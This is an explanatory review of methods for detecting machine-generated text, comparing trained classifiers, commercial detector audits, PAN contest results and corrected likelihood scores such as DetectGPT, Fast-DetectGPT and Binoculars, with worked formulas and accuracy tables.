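For *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI built a classifier that used logistic regression on TF-IDF features. Guessing would have been 50% accurate. On text that GPT-2 wrote with top-k sampling (k = 40), the classifier's accuracy ranged from 97% for the smallest GPT-2 model to 93% for the largest. On pure samples, it ranged from 88% to 74%. The difference between the two sampling methods probably comes from rare words. Top-k sampling makes rare words scarcer and common words more frequent, and both changes show up in word counts. Pure sampling leaves the generator's vocabulary intact, and a larger generator's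 vocabulary is closer to a human one. On top-k text, this classifier beat OpenAI's probability threshold.

### How a fine-tuned classifier works

RoBERTa starts with far more information about language because, like BERT, it was first trained to fill in missing words in a huge collection of text. To make a detector, OpenAI added a small output layer that turns RoBERTa's internal representation of a text into a score. It then trained the model on labelled human and GPT-2 texts, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to bring the scores closer to the correct labels. OpenAI used two versions of RoBERTa, with 125 million and 356 million parameters.

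Each layer of RoBERTa combines information from all positions in the text, so the detector can respond to patterns that word counts miss, such as the constantly repeated name that students noticed in the GLTR experiment.

OpenAI's detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. Its accuracy passed roughly 90% once a text had about 70 English words. OpenAI also found that a fine-tuned RoBERTa detected GPT-2's text better than a fine-tuned GPT-2 of the same size. This partly contradicted "Defending Against Neural Fake News", the paper that introduced the fake-news generator Grover, which had argued that the best detector for a generator's text is the generator itself.

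### What happened when the sampling method changed

OpenAI then tested how well the larger RoBERTa detector coped with text unlike its training examples. Four sizes of GPT-2 and three sampling methods make 12 kinds of machine text. OpenAI trained a detector on each kind and tested it on all 12, which gave a 12-by-12 table of accuracies. Each test used 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts, each 510 tokens long. These are the results of two of the detectors on text from the largest GPT-2, which had also supplied their training examples:

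| Sampling method in training | Tested on pure samples | Tested on top-k | Tested on top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 50.2% | 99.1% | 73.3% |
| Top-p | 94.4% | 96.4% | 96.0% |

The detector trained on top-k text was nearly perfect on other top-k text but no better than chance on pure samples, although the same model generated both. It had probably learned to treat the absence of unlikely words as a sign of machine text. Pure samples contain unlikely words, so the detector would have labelled nearly every text human, which gives about 50% accuracy when half the texts are human.

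Training on text generated with top-p sampling, which OpenAI calls nucleus sampling, largely solved the problem. OpenAI had chosen the top-p limit for each of these examples at random between 0.8 and 1.0. A limit of 0.8 excludes many unlikely words and a limit of 1.0 excludes none, so the training texts covered a range of settings that includes pure sampling. The detector therefore had to rely on features that persist across those settings. Its accuracy on top-k text was slightly lower, at 96.4% instead of 99.1%.

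The size of the generator also mattered. Detectors trained on text from large versions of GPT-2 worked well on text from small ones, but detectors trained on text from small versions did worse on text from large ones. This is a problem for any trained classifier, because its developer can only collect text from existing generators, and the next one may be too different.

### Broader training data since then

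Thorat offers more recent evidence that breadth helps. Thorat trained five tiny classifiers, each on a different collection, and tested each on all five collections. The classifier trained on DetectRL, which covers four kinds of text and four generators, had an AUROC of 0.98 on DetectRL but only 0.70 on DACTYL and 0.64 on MAGA-Bench. The one trained on DACTYL, which covers 12 kinds of text and 25 generators, had an AUROC of at least 0.77 on every collection.

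Simply pooling collections can reinforce accidental clues, so Thorat used the five classifiers to choose texts. A classifier voted to reject a text if it was fairly confident about the author and wrong, since such texts are often mislabelled or garbled. Thorat kept a text if at least three classifiers voted to keep it and at most one voted to reject it, which left about 1.17 million texts from three collections. A much larger model, ModernBERT-large, trained on these texts reached an AUROC of 0.94 on DetectRL, which was not among the three. The tiny classifiers, each trained on one of the three collections, had reached 0.77 to 0.86. Some of that gain must come from the larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

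In *On the Effectiveness of LLM-Specific Fine-Tuning for Detecting AI-Generated Text*, Gromadzki, Wróblewska and Kaliska (2026) tested whether several narrow detectors could replace a broad one. They collected human texts from ten sources and machine texts from 21 generators, and trained only a final layer on top of existing language models. Their best broad detector labelled 99.6% of tokens correctly. They also combined 21 detectors, each specialised in one generator, and flagged a text if any of them did. This combination labelled only 71% of texts correctly. A combination of six detectors, mostly specialised in families of generators, reached 81%.

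The rule for combining the detectors explains much of this failure. If each of 21 detectors independently flagged 5% of human texts, 66% of human texts would get at least one false flag. The 99.6% accuracy also calls for caution, because the test texts came from the same ten sources and 21 generators as the training texts. Gromadzki and colleagues warn that accuracy could be lower on new or heavily paraphrased text.

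### An audit of commercial detectors

Companies that sell detectors can afford far more training data than most researchers. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, and an open RoBERTa detector trained on GPT-2 output. They used 1,992 human texts from before 2020: 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Four generators current in mid-2025 each wrote a counterpart to every text, with similar content and length.

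All four detectors depend on training data. The RoBERTa model and Pangram are both trained classifiers of the kind described above. Thorat borrows mirror prompting, one of Pangram's published methods. A developer has a language model guess a prompt that could have led to a human article, then gives that prompt to a generator. The human and machine texts then share a topic, so a classifier can't use the topic to tell them apart. For OriginalityAI and GPTZero, Jabarian and Imas say only that each company has its own private training data and its own way of choosing a threshold.

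The table gives error rates when a score of 0.5 or more counts as machine-written.

| Detector | Human texts flagged | GPT-4.1 texts missed | Claude Opus 4 texts missed | Claude Sonnet 4 texts missed | Gemini 2.0 Flash texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| OriginalityAI | 0.1% | 16.1% | 37.3% | 18.8% | 2.7% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
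| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

Pangram flagged none of the 1,992 human texts, though its actual false-positive rate could still be up to about 0.15%. OriginalityAI missed over a third of the Claude Opus 4 texts at this threshold, although its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every combination of generator and text type. Many machine texts scored below 0.5 but still above most human texts, so a lower threshold would have caught most of them.

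The RoBERTa detector missed few machine texts only because it flagged almost everything. Its AUROC ranged from 0.40 to 0.78, depending on the generator and the kind of text. In 2019, OpenAI's detectors of this type were about 95% accurate on GPT-2, so a trained classifier can become useless when its training data isn't updated to include newer generators. Defenders of trained classifiers can cite the commercial products' better results as evidence that broader training data helps. But those products may also use larger models or better designs, and the audit can't show how much of their lead comes from broader data.

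The products differed more on short and disguised texts. On passages of under 50 words, Pangram's AUROC stayed between 0.96 and 1, while GPTZero's fell as low as 0.78. Jabarian and Imas also ran the machine texts through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to evade detection. GPTZero then missed about half or more of them in most categories. Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer texts, while OriginalityAI missed about 5% of those and up to 21% of the shorter ones.

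The audit shows how accurate trained detectors can be on text from 2025 generators. It did not include log-perplexity or log-rank, so it doesn't measure how much more accurate trained detectors are than these simple scores.

### The PAN contests

PAN, a yearly series of contests in text analysis, comes closer to a direct comparison. Teams submit finished software, and the organisers run it on texts the teams haven't seen. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which had 24 entries. The texts were mainly essays, news articles and passages from 19th-century novels. Fourteen language models wrote the machine versions from summaries and were told to imitate the original author's style.

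The organisers made some of the test texts harder to classify. They told models to write like a seven-year-old or to put the verb at the end of each sentence, and they ran other texts through an automatic paraphraser. Some of the human essays came from volunteers who had tried to hide their style. Teams in a related contest, ELOQUENT, contributed machine texts designed to evade the detectors. The final score averages five measures, including AUROC and F1, over the parts of the test.

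| System | Method | Score | Human texts flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning entry (Macko) | Fine-tuned language model | 0.989 | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Word-count baseline | Trained on word sequences | 0.922 | 10.6% | 9.3% |
| LOG-AID | Logistic regression on averages | 0.865 | 13.1% | 19.6% |
| Binoculars baseline | Two language models, tuned threshold | 0.863 | 26.3% | 17.3% |

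Titze and Halvani reported lower scores for LOG-AID and its competitors because of an error that the organisers made on the ELOQUENT texts and later corrected.

LOG-AID's logistic regression uses only six averages, including log-rank and surprisal (average surprisal is log-perplexity). It was trained but had no access to the words, and it did hardly better than Binoculars and clearly worse than word counts. The averages had apparently lost information that training could not restore. Another entry, by Basani and Chen, is consistent with this. It used GPT-2 to measure the mean surprisal of a text and how surprisal varies and changes through it. It scored 0.891, better than LOG-AID, though the two entries also used different scoring models and classifiers.

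Despite the winner's large lead, fine-tuning a language model is not enough by itself. Several fine-tuned models scored below the word-count baseline, and the second-placed entry, at 0.929, barely beat it. The winner, Macko, fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B and replaced letters in some training texts with look-alike characters. Macko then chose the final version of the detector by testing candidates on 2,000 outside texts in seven languages, drawn from 18 collections. Broad data can therefore help a developer reject a detector that relies on clues specific to its training data, even if the detector never trains on the broad data. Macko's detector still missed 42% of the paraphrased texts, though the paraphraser had garbled many of them.

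Trained systems' scores also dropped more between validation and the final test. Voznyuk, Gritsai and Grabovoy (2025), in *Team Advacheck at PAN*, reported a score of 0.9995 on the validation texts, which the organisers had shared in advance, but their entry scored 0.924 in the contest. The word-count baseline fell from 0.978 to 0.922. Binoculars fell only from 0.877 to 0.863, according to the validation figures on PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), a page for the next edition. The trained systems still scored higher than Binoculars in the contest, but by less than they had on the validation texts.

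A separate part of the 2025 contest required entrants to sort texts into six degrees of human and machine collaboration, such as a human draft that a machine had polished. Even with broad training data, the best of 21 entries reached an F1 of only 0.65.

For 2026, PAN announced new generators and undisclosed ways of disguising machine text, but kept the same kinds of text. The leaderboard in Thorat's paper puts the team Suspiciously Coherent first with 0.975 and Thorat second with 0.974. The 2025 winner, which the organisers included as a baseline, scored 0.968, so last year's approach still worked well on familiar kinds of text. Condrey's entry combined a fine-tuned model with word counts, measures of style and GPT-2 perplexity. It was less stable, with an AUROC of 0.98 on the 2025 test but 0.89 on the 2026 test.

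Even the leading entries scored lower on text from outside the main test. Thorat's entry scored 0.974 on the main test but 0.911 on the 2026 ELOQUENT texts. Part of this drop came from a final adjustment that Thorat had fitted to other collections. Without it, the entry scored 0.960 on the main test and 0.920 on the ELOQUENT texts.

### Why private training data weakens the case

Critics of the commercial results reply that nobody outside the companies can tell which test texts differ from the detectors' training data. Jabarian and Imas took their human texts from public collections, including CC-News articles, Yelp reviews and a well-known corpus of blogs. Thorat discloses using material from all three to build a detector, so readers can discount its results on similar texts. Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero may have used the same collections. If so, their low false-positive rates could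 reflect exposure to these sources as well as a general ability to recognise human writing.

The same uncertainty applies to the machine texts. Anyone could obtain output from the four generators before the audit, and a company could also have trained its detector on text from StealthGPT. This would be legitimate, since detectors should be trained on output from the generators people use. But the audit would then have measured performance on text similar to the training data, while the dispute over how trained classifiers compare with the simple scores is mostly about text unlike the training data.

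PAN reduces this problem by keeping its test texts hidden, but the large language models inside the entries were also trained on private data. Bevendorff and colleagues were almost sure that most of their generators had been trained on the novels used in the contest, and the same may be true of the models that teams turned into detectors. A cleaner test would use unpublished human writing from after a detector's release and machine text from even newer generators. Jabarian and Imas recommend routine public audits, similar to stress tests for banks, because they expect their own results to go out of date.

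## The view that a raw average must be corrected for the passage

Other researchers keep the scoring model's probabilities but object to using their unadjusted average. The average depends on how predictable a text's subject and style are as well as on who wrote it, and a single threshold cannot separate the two. Suppose human poems typically have a log-perplexity of 3.8 and machine-written poems 3.0, while human instruction manuals have 2.0 and machine-written manuals 1.4. The machine text is more predictable in each pair, but a threshold of 2.5 would flag the human manual and miss the machine poem.

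A corrected score compares a passage's measured predictability with an estimate of how predictable it ought to be. If the expected log-perplexity is 3.6 for the poems and 1.8 for the manuals, both human texts score 0.2 above expectation, the machine poem 0.6 below and the machine manual 0.4 below. A single cut-off at 0.3 below expectation then sorts all four correctly. The expected value is hard to estimate because the detector has only the finished text.

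### The hidden-prompt problem

The objection is strongest for chatbots, because users can ask them for anything. Hans and colleagues call this the "capybara problem", after they asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. A reply that mentions capybaras and black holes is predictable given the request, but very surprising to a detector that sees only the reply. The Falcon model gave GPT-4's reply a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts in their data, so a raw threshold would have classified it as human. Prompts can also lower log-perplexity. Anyone asked to continue "1, 2, 3" will write "4, 5, 6", which is highly predictable whoever the author is.

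Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, state the problem as a formula. If f(x) is the share of requests that use prompt x, the probability that a chatbot produces text y is

P(y) = Σ f(x) · P(y | x), summed over all prompts x

Researchers normally compute only P(y | empty prompt), which Bahri and Wieting call "incorrect". It can differ greatly from P(y). Suppose one request in a million asks for the capybara astrophysicist. By the formula, P(y) is at least a millionth of the reply's probability given that prompt. Compared with scoring the reply given its prompt, using P(y) adds at most ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 to the total of −ln p, or 0.1 to the log-perplexity of a 138-token reply, so an unusual prompt would hardly matter. But nobody can list every prompt and its frequency, and Bahri and Wieting themselves still use the empty prompt. Corrected scores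 are attempts to work around this problem.

### Dividing log-perplexity by log-rank

Su and colleagues proposed the cheapest correction in 2023, the log-likelihood log-rank ratio (LRR):

LRR = log-perplexity / log-rank

A high LRR suggests machine text. For the six-token texts in the worked example, LRR is 1.86 for the human text and 3.61 for the machine text. If the machine text had been a poem with both averages twice as high, its log-perplexity would have been 2.99, above the human text's 2.77, but its LRR would still have been 3.61.

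Log-rank isn't strictly an expected value, so the ratio corrects for a passage's difficulty only to the extent that difficulty raises both averages in proportion. The ratio is also undefined for a text in which every token is the scoring model's first choice, because the average log-rank is then 0.

In the seven-generator comparison described earlier, LRR beat log-rank, the better of the two simple scores, by an average AUROC of 0.02 on news, 0.08 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.01 on stories. It helped most where log-rank was failing. On Wikipedia paragraphs from the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, LRR scored 0.69 and log-rank scored 0.48. On news from the OPT model of the same size, LRR scored 0.84, slightly below log-rank's 0.86.

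The gain also depended on how the text was sampled. With top-p sampling, LRR stayed 0.06 ahead of log-rank on Wikipedia paragraphs but fell slightly behind it on news and stories. LRR needs no extra passes through the model because it uses numbers the detector has already computed.

### Comparing a text with reworded copies

DetectGPT estimates the expected value from the text itself. Mitchell and colleagues hid two-word stretches of a passage until 15% of its words were missing, and had T5, a model that fills gaps in text, supply replacements. They repeated this about 100 times, scored every copy, and computed

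DetectGPT = (ln p(text) − average ln p(copies)) / standard deviation of ln p(copies)

The copies share the passage's subject and most of its wording, so they should be about as hard to predict as the passage itself. Suppose a machine-written poem has a log-perplexity of 3.0 and its copies average 3.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the copies are as long as the original, the poem's score is 3. A human-written manual with a log-perplexity of 2.0, whose copies average 2.05 with the same standard deviation, scores only 0.5, although its raw log-perplexity is much lower.

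The method assumes that a generator's text lies near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any rewording makes it less probable. Human wording has no such tie to the model, so some rewordings raise the probability and others lower it. Mitchell and colleagues link this to curvature. For a smooth function f and small random steps z that are equally likely in opposite directions,

f(x) − average f(x + z) ≈ −tr(H) / 2

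where H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at x, and tr(H), the sum of its diagonal entries, adds up the curvature in all directions. At a peak the curvature is negative and the average drop is positive. Text is not continuous, so the argument treats a rewording as a small step in a space of meanings. This is why the quality of the replacements matters. Random words would make any passage less probable, whoever wrote it, and Mitchell and colleagues found that they worked poorly.

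In the comparison with five open generators described earlier, DetectGPT beat the best simple score by an average of 0.10 AUROC on news, 0.05 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.01 on stories. It lost in only one of the 15 combinations of generator and text type, stories by GPT-NeoX. Mitchell and colleagues also tested 150 texts of each type from GPT-3 and Jurassic-2 Jumbo. DetectGPT averaged 0.83 on these and log-perplexity 0.69, though log-perplexity was ahead by 0.01 on GPT-3's stories.

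Their best evidence that the correction works is a plot of the average drop in log-probability for four kinds of text. With GPT-Neo as the generator, a threshold slightly below 0.1 generally separated human from machine text in all four. A user could therefore choose a threshold without knowing the kind of text, which isn't possible with a raw average.

Su and colleagues applied the same idea to ranks, in a score they call normalized perturbed log-rank (NPR):

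NPR = average log-rank of the copies / log-rank of the text

With 50 copies per text, NPR beat log-rank by 0.10 on news, 0.06 on Wikipedia paragraphs and 0.02 on stories. It beat DetectGPT by 0.01 to 0.02 with the same copies. On the Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, NPR with about 10 copies matched DetectGPT with about 100. When Su and colleagues replaced T5, the rewording model, with a smaller version, NPR lost 0.04 on average and DetectGPT lost 0.08.

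Neither NPR nor DetectGPT worked on the hardest case, the LLaMA model's Wikipedia paragraphs, where they scored 0.49 and 0.47. LRR did much better there with a single pass.

Both methods take a lot of computation. With 100 copies, DetectGPT needs 100 rewordings from T5 and 101 passes through the scoring model for each text. The scoring model has to process each copy from the beginning because changing one word alters the context for every later word.

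### Comparing each token with its alternatives

Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, removed most of this cost by leaving the context alone. At each position, their method keeps the original preceding text and asks how probable the other possible tokens would have been there. It needs no reworded copies, because the scoring model already assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The score is

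Fast-DetectGPT = (ln p(text) − μ) / σ

where μ is the ln p expected if every token were drawn afresh from the model's predictions at that position, and σ is the standard deviation of that value. High scores suggest machine text.

The textbook example "So long and thanks for" shows the calculation for one token. The expected surprisal, meaning the average of −ln p over "all", "the", "your" and "that", weighted by their probabilities, is

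0.44 × 0.82 + 0.33 × 1.11 + 0.15 × 1.90 + 0.08 × 2.53 = 1.21

If the next word is "all", its surprisal is 0.39 below expectation, which points towards a machine, while "your" would be 0.68 above, which points towards a person.

The expected surprisal is the entropy that GLTR used as a separate test, so the numerator is the entropy minus the log-perplexity, multiplied by the number of tokens. This handles the "Her name was" example, where even the scoring model's most probable name has a surprisal of 3.00. No name is more probable, so the expected surprisal is also at least 3.00, and the token no longer looks human.

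If the scoring model also generated the text by pure sampling, the text's surprisal will match the expected surprisal on average, so the formula should give a score close to zero. Bao and colleagues report scores of around 3 for machine text and around 0 for human text. Their generators must therefore have produced likely tokens more often than pure sampling from the scoring model would, as happens with truncated sampling.

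In the main test of Fast-DetectGPT, five open generators of 1.5 to 20 billion parameters scored their own news, Wikipedia paragraphs and stories, with 500 machine texts of each type. Fast-DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.99, against 0.90 for log-rank and 0.87 for log-perplexity. Entropy alone averaged 0.50, the same as guessing, but was valuable as a baseline for log-perplexity. This is good evidence for correcting the raw average.

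Fast-DetectGPT needs one pass if the same model supplies the alternatives and the scores, and two if separate models do. On news from the five generators, it finished in 233 seconds on one graphics processor, while DetectGPT took 79,113 seconds, or about 22 hours.

### Dividing by the surprise between two models

Binoculars, which Hans and colleagues introduced in 2024, obtains the expected value from a pair of related models. Call them A and B. At each position, the method takes A's predictions for the next token and calculates the average surprisal that B would assign to tokens drawn from them. The average of this over the whole text is the log cross-perplexity. In symbols, with a(v) and b(v) for the probabilities that A and B give to token v,

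log cross-perplexity = average over positions of −Σ a(v) ln b(v)

Binoculars = log-perplexity under A / log cross-perplexity

Low values suggest machine text. Suppose A makes the textbook predictions and B is the more confident model from the first section, which gives the same four words probabilities of 0.58, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.02. The denominator is then 1.32, so the ratio is 0.62 if the next word is "all" and 1.43 if it is "your". The real score divides the two averages for the whole text rather than averaging these single-word ratios.

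If A and B were the same model, the denominator would be the ordinary entropy, so the method is close to Fast-DetectGPT but divides instead of subtracting. Hans and colleagues used Falcon-7B and its instruction-tuned version. The two models must share a vocabulary because the formula matches their probabilities token by token, and each text must be run through both.

Human texts average about 1 on this scale, and random sequences of tokens about 1.35. Hans and colleagues set their threshold at 0.901. The capybara passage scored 0.73, so the correction reversed the verdict raw log-perplexity would have given. Dividing its log-perplexity of 2.20 by 0.73 gives a denominator of about 3.0, so the two models' predictions implied a much less predictable text. DetectGPT still misclassified the passage, with a score of 0.14 against a threshold of 0.17.

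A single passage is weak evidence, but Hans and colleagues also tested Binoculars on a large public collection of GPT-3 and GPT-4 replies to very varied requests. With one threshold, it detected 92% of the GPT-3 replies and 90% of the GPT-4 replies. They then asked a Llama 2 chat model to write in the voice of the astronomer Carl Sagan, to avoid robotic wording, or to talk like a pirate. The pirate style reduced the detection rate the most, but only by 1%.

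Hans and colleagues compared Binoculars mainly with DetectGPT and with two detectors tuned to ChatGPT's output. Its lead over raw log-perplexity is therefore easier to see in La Cava and Tagarelli's comparison on RAID, described earlier, where Binoculars made far fewer errors of both kinds.

### What happens when the detector lacks the prompt

The summary experiment by Taguchi and colleagues, in which both simple scores failed without the prompt, also covered the corrected scores. It used 200 human texts and 200 machine summaries, and the corrected scores split into two groups:

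| Score | AUROC without the prompt | AUROC with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Log-rank | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| DetectGPT | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| LRR | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| NPR | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Binoculars | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Only the machine texts came with a prompt, so the left-hand column is more informative. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which compute an expected value at every position, kept most of their accuracy. The ratio of the two simple scores and the two methods based on rewording hardly improved on the raw averages.

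The test put DetectGPT and NPR at a disadvantage because they had only five reworded copies per text, with only 10% of each changed. To measure the effect, Taguchi and colleagues restricted Fast-DetectGPT in the same way, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.64. When it had alternatives at every position, its AUROC was 0.78 with five samples and 0.82 with ten. Comparing every token therefore seems to matter more than drawing thousands of samples. DetectGPT did not improve with ten copies and 30% of each text changed, though Mitchell and colleagues recommend 100 copies.

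Even an AUROC of 0.88 leaves many errors, and Taguchi and colleagues suggest that practical use would require one in the high 0.90s. RADAR, a classifier trained in competition with a paraphrasing program, reached 0.94 on the same task without the prompt.

The correction should succeed only partly, because the models that supply the expected values also run without the prompt. When "capybara" first appears in a passage about astrophysics, the scoring model can't predict it, so the word's surprisal is far above the expected value. Later mentions are easier to predict from the preceding text. A correction can adjust for positions where many continuations are plausible, but this doesn't help with a particular word that only the prompt would explain.

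### Using the effect of assistant training

A method from 2026 measures the text against a different expectation, namely the surprisal that a model would have assigned before its developers turned it into an assistant. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model* computes

score = Σ ln (probability under the instruction-tuned model / probability under the base model)

over all the tokens in the text. High values suggest machine text. If a token has a probability of 0.10 under the base model and 0.30 under the tuned one, it adds ln 3 = 1.10. If a strange subject makes a token equally improbable under both, it adds nothing.

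The name comes from the way developers train assistants. They give a model a numerical reward for replies that people prefer and penalize it for moving too far from the base model. The solution to this problem has a known form:

tuned probability = base probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z is constant for a given prompt. Solving for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, plus a constant. Anyone who has both versions of a model can therefore estimate the reward for a text without further training. Most current generators went through similar training, so their text should have a high reward. Like the simple scores, the method uses an empty prompt.

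The paper evaluates the method on DetectRL, whose machine texts come from four generators of 2023: GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2. These are the AUROCs in the test across generators, with two families of small scoring models:

| Score | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | Gemma 2 (2 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Log-rank | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| LRR | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.69 | 0.70 |
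| Binoculars | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Implicit reward | 0.97 | 0.87 |

With the Llama models, the implicit reward improved on both simple scores by 0.17, but it required a second pass. With the Gemma models, the gain was 0.11 but didn't hold in every test. When the human texts had been paraphrased, polished or machine-translated, the implicit reward scored only 0.81 with Gemma, while raw log-perplexity scored 0.93. Gemma's implicit reward also trailed log-perplexity in the tests on text length, with F1 scores of about 0.6 against 0.7. This may be partly because the formula adds up the tokens' scores without dividing by the number of tokens, so a threshold that suits short texts may not suit long ones.

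The implicit reward averaged 91.8 with Llama across all the tests in the benchmark, ahead of Binoculars at 87.7. With Gemma, it averaged 77.1, just behind Binoculars at 77.8. These averages combine AUROC and F1 scores.

### The reply from defenders of the simple scores

Defenders of log-perplexity and log-rank can point out that every correction starts from the same predictions. *Multi-Level Contextual Token Relation Modeling for Machine-Generated Text Detection* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) puts log-likelihood, entropy, DetectGPT, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars into one framework. Each method scores every token, combines the scores into one number and compares that number with a threshold. Wu and colleagues argue that randomness in a generator's choices distorts the token scores, and that combining the scores more cleverly doesn't fix this. They propose adjusting the token scores with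 a calibration learned from labelled texts.

Both sides of the comparison depend on the same scoring model, so a poor model harms both. If the model has learned little of a language, its estimate of how predictable a passage should be is as unreliable as the probability it assigns to the passage.

Defenders can also point to results outside the papers that introduced each correction. The table gives average AUROCs from two papers. The first two columns come from *Training-free LLM-generated Text Detection by Mining Token Probability Sequences* (2024). In one column, 12 open generators scored their own text. In the other, GPT-J scored text from GPT-4 Turbo and 11 of those generators. The last two columns come from Bao and colleagues, who in 2023 used GPT-Neo to score news, stories and medical answers written by ChatGPT and GPT-4.

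| Score | Generator scores itself | GPT-J scores 12 generators | GPT-Neo scores ChatGPT | GPT-Neo scores GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-perplexity | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Log-rank | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| LRR | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| NPR | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| DetectGPT | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 |

DetectGPT beat the best simple score almost everywhere in its own paper, but here it is below log-rank in all four columns. LRR helps with the open generators, most of which are raw text predictors, but does clearly worse than either simple score on the two chat assistants. Fast-DetectGPT is the only correction here that helps throughout. Its lead over the better simple score ranges from 0.02 on ChatGPT to 0.12 when the generator is also the scoring model, but in the DetectRL tests above it fell below log-perplexity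 with both scoring models. Those tests used small instruction-tuned models for scoring, whereas GPT-J and GPT-Neo are raw text predictors, so a correction that works with one kind of scoring model may fail with another.

Some of the averages also include cases where there was little to correct. When GPT-J scored text from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, both simple scores had an AUROC above 0.99, while LRR's was 0.97. The same paper's detector, Lastde, divides log-likelihood by a measure of how irregularly the probabilities fluctuate from token to token. It averaged 0.86 with GPT-J as the scoring model, about the same as Fast-DetectGPT, and also needs just one pass.

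A correction can discard useful evidence. Correcting makes sense if a passage's general predictability comes from its subject, but a chat assistant may itself choose predictable subjects and constructions. Bao and colleagues' figures suggest that this happens, since ChatGPT's texts had lower entropy than human texts in about 73% of pairs, and GPT-4's did in about 62%. A raw average uses this difference, while a score that subtracts log-perplexity from entropy loses part of it. Fast-DetectGPT still did better than the raw average on those texts, so the correction helped more than it hurt, but this may not be true for other generators.

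Bahri and Wieting provide a useful check because their human and machine texts answer the same prompts, which removes much of the difference in subject. They had Gemma-7B-instruct reply to requests for brainstorming, summaries and general answers, and cut the texts to 100 tokens. Each reply carried one of six watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that help a developer recognise its model's output, but the detectors tested here did not use them. They chose each threshold on a separate set of questions and answers. Across the six versions, log-likelihood computed with Gemma itself was 90% to 92% accurate. LRR, also computed with Gemma, was 2 to 7 points less accurate. Binoculars was 1 to 3 points more accurate than log-likelihood, although it used the two Falcon models without access to the generator.

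## Why machine text scores as predictable, and whether the newest models' text still does

The simple scores assume that a scoring model assigns a higher probability to machine text than to human text. This is called the likelihood hypothesis, and most of the corrected scores assume a version of it too. It held for most of the generators that researchers tested between 2019 and 2023. But it can fail, and in a test on three models from early 2026, both simple scores did little better than guessing.

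### The two parts of an expected log-perplexity

Suppose a source, which may be a person or a generator, picks token v next with probability s(v), while the scoring model gives that token a probability of p(v). On average, the next token then adds this amount to the sum behind the log-perplexity:

−Σ s(v) ln p(v) = −Σ s(v) ln s(v) + Σ s(v) ln (s(v) / p(v))

Each sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first sum on the right is the source's entropy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the source from the scoring model. It is zero when the scoring model's probabilities match the source's habits exactly, and positive otherwise. Averaging over all positions in a text gives

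expected log-perplexity = entropy of the source + divergence of the source from the scoring model

A low log-perplexity therefore indicates machine-generated text only if this total is lower for the generator than for people, which the formula does not guarantee. In the following example, the scoring model gives four possible tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05.

| Source | Its own probabilities | Entropy | Divergence | Expected log-perplexity | Expected log-rank |
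|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who varies the wording | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.31 | 1.70 | 0.79 |
| Person who prefers the usual wording | 0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Machine, pure sampling | 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 | 1.14 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.44 |
| Machine, top two tokens only | 0.625, 0.375, 0, 0 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Machine, temperature 0.5 | 0.68, 0.25, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

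The machine that samples from the unaltered distribution is more predictable than the person who varies the wording, but less predictable than the person who prefers the usual wording. Its divergence is zero, but its entropy is higher than the second person's entropy and divergence combined. Expected log-rank doesn't split into entropy and divergence. It is the average of ln r, where r is a token's rank, weighted by how often the source picks each token.

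Kashtan and Kipnis (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, give the version of this result for long texts. If the source and the scoring model are both stationary processes, meaning that their statistical properties stay the same throughout, the log-perplexity of a single text converges to the entropy plus the divergence as the text grows. (They use base-2 logarithms, so 1.14 becomes 1.65 bits.) Real text meets this condition only roughly. For example, they found that longer sentences have a lower average log-perplexity and that the first sentence of a paragraph tends to be harder to predict than the rest.

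The result implies that a longer text makes the test more reliable only if the totals for people and machines differ. Even a slight difference will separate them given enough text, but if the totals are equal, more text only brings both averages closer to the same value.

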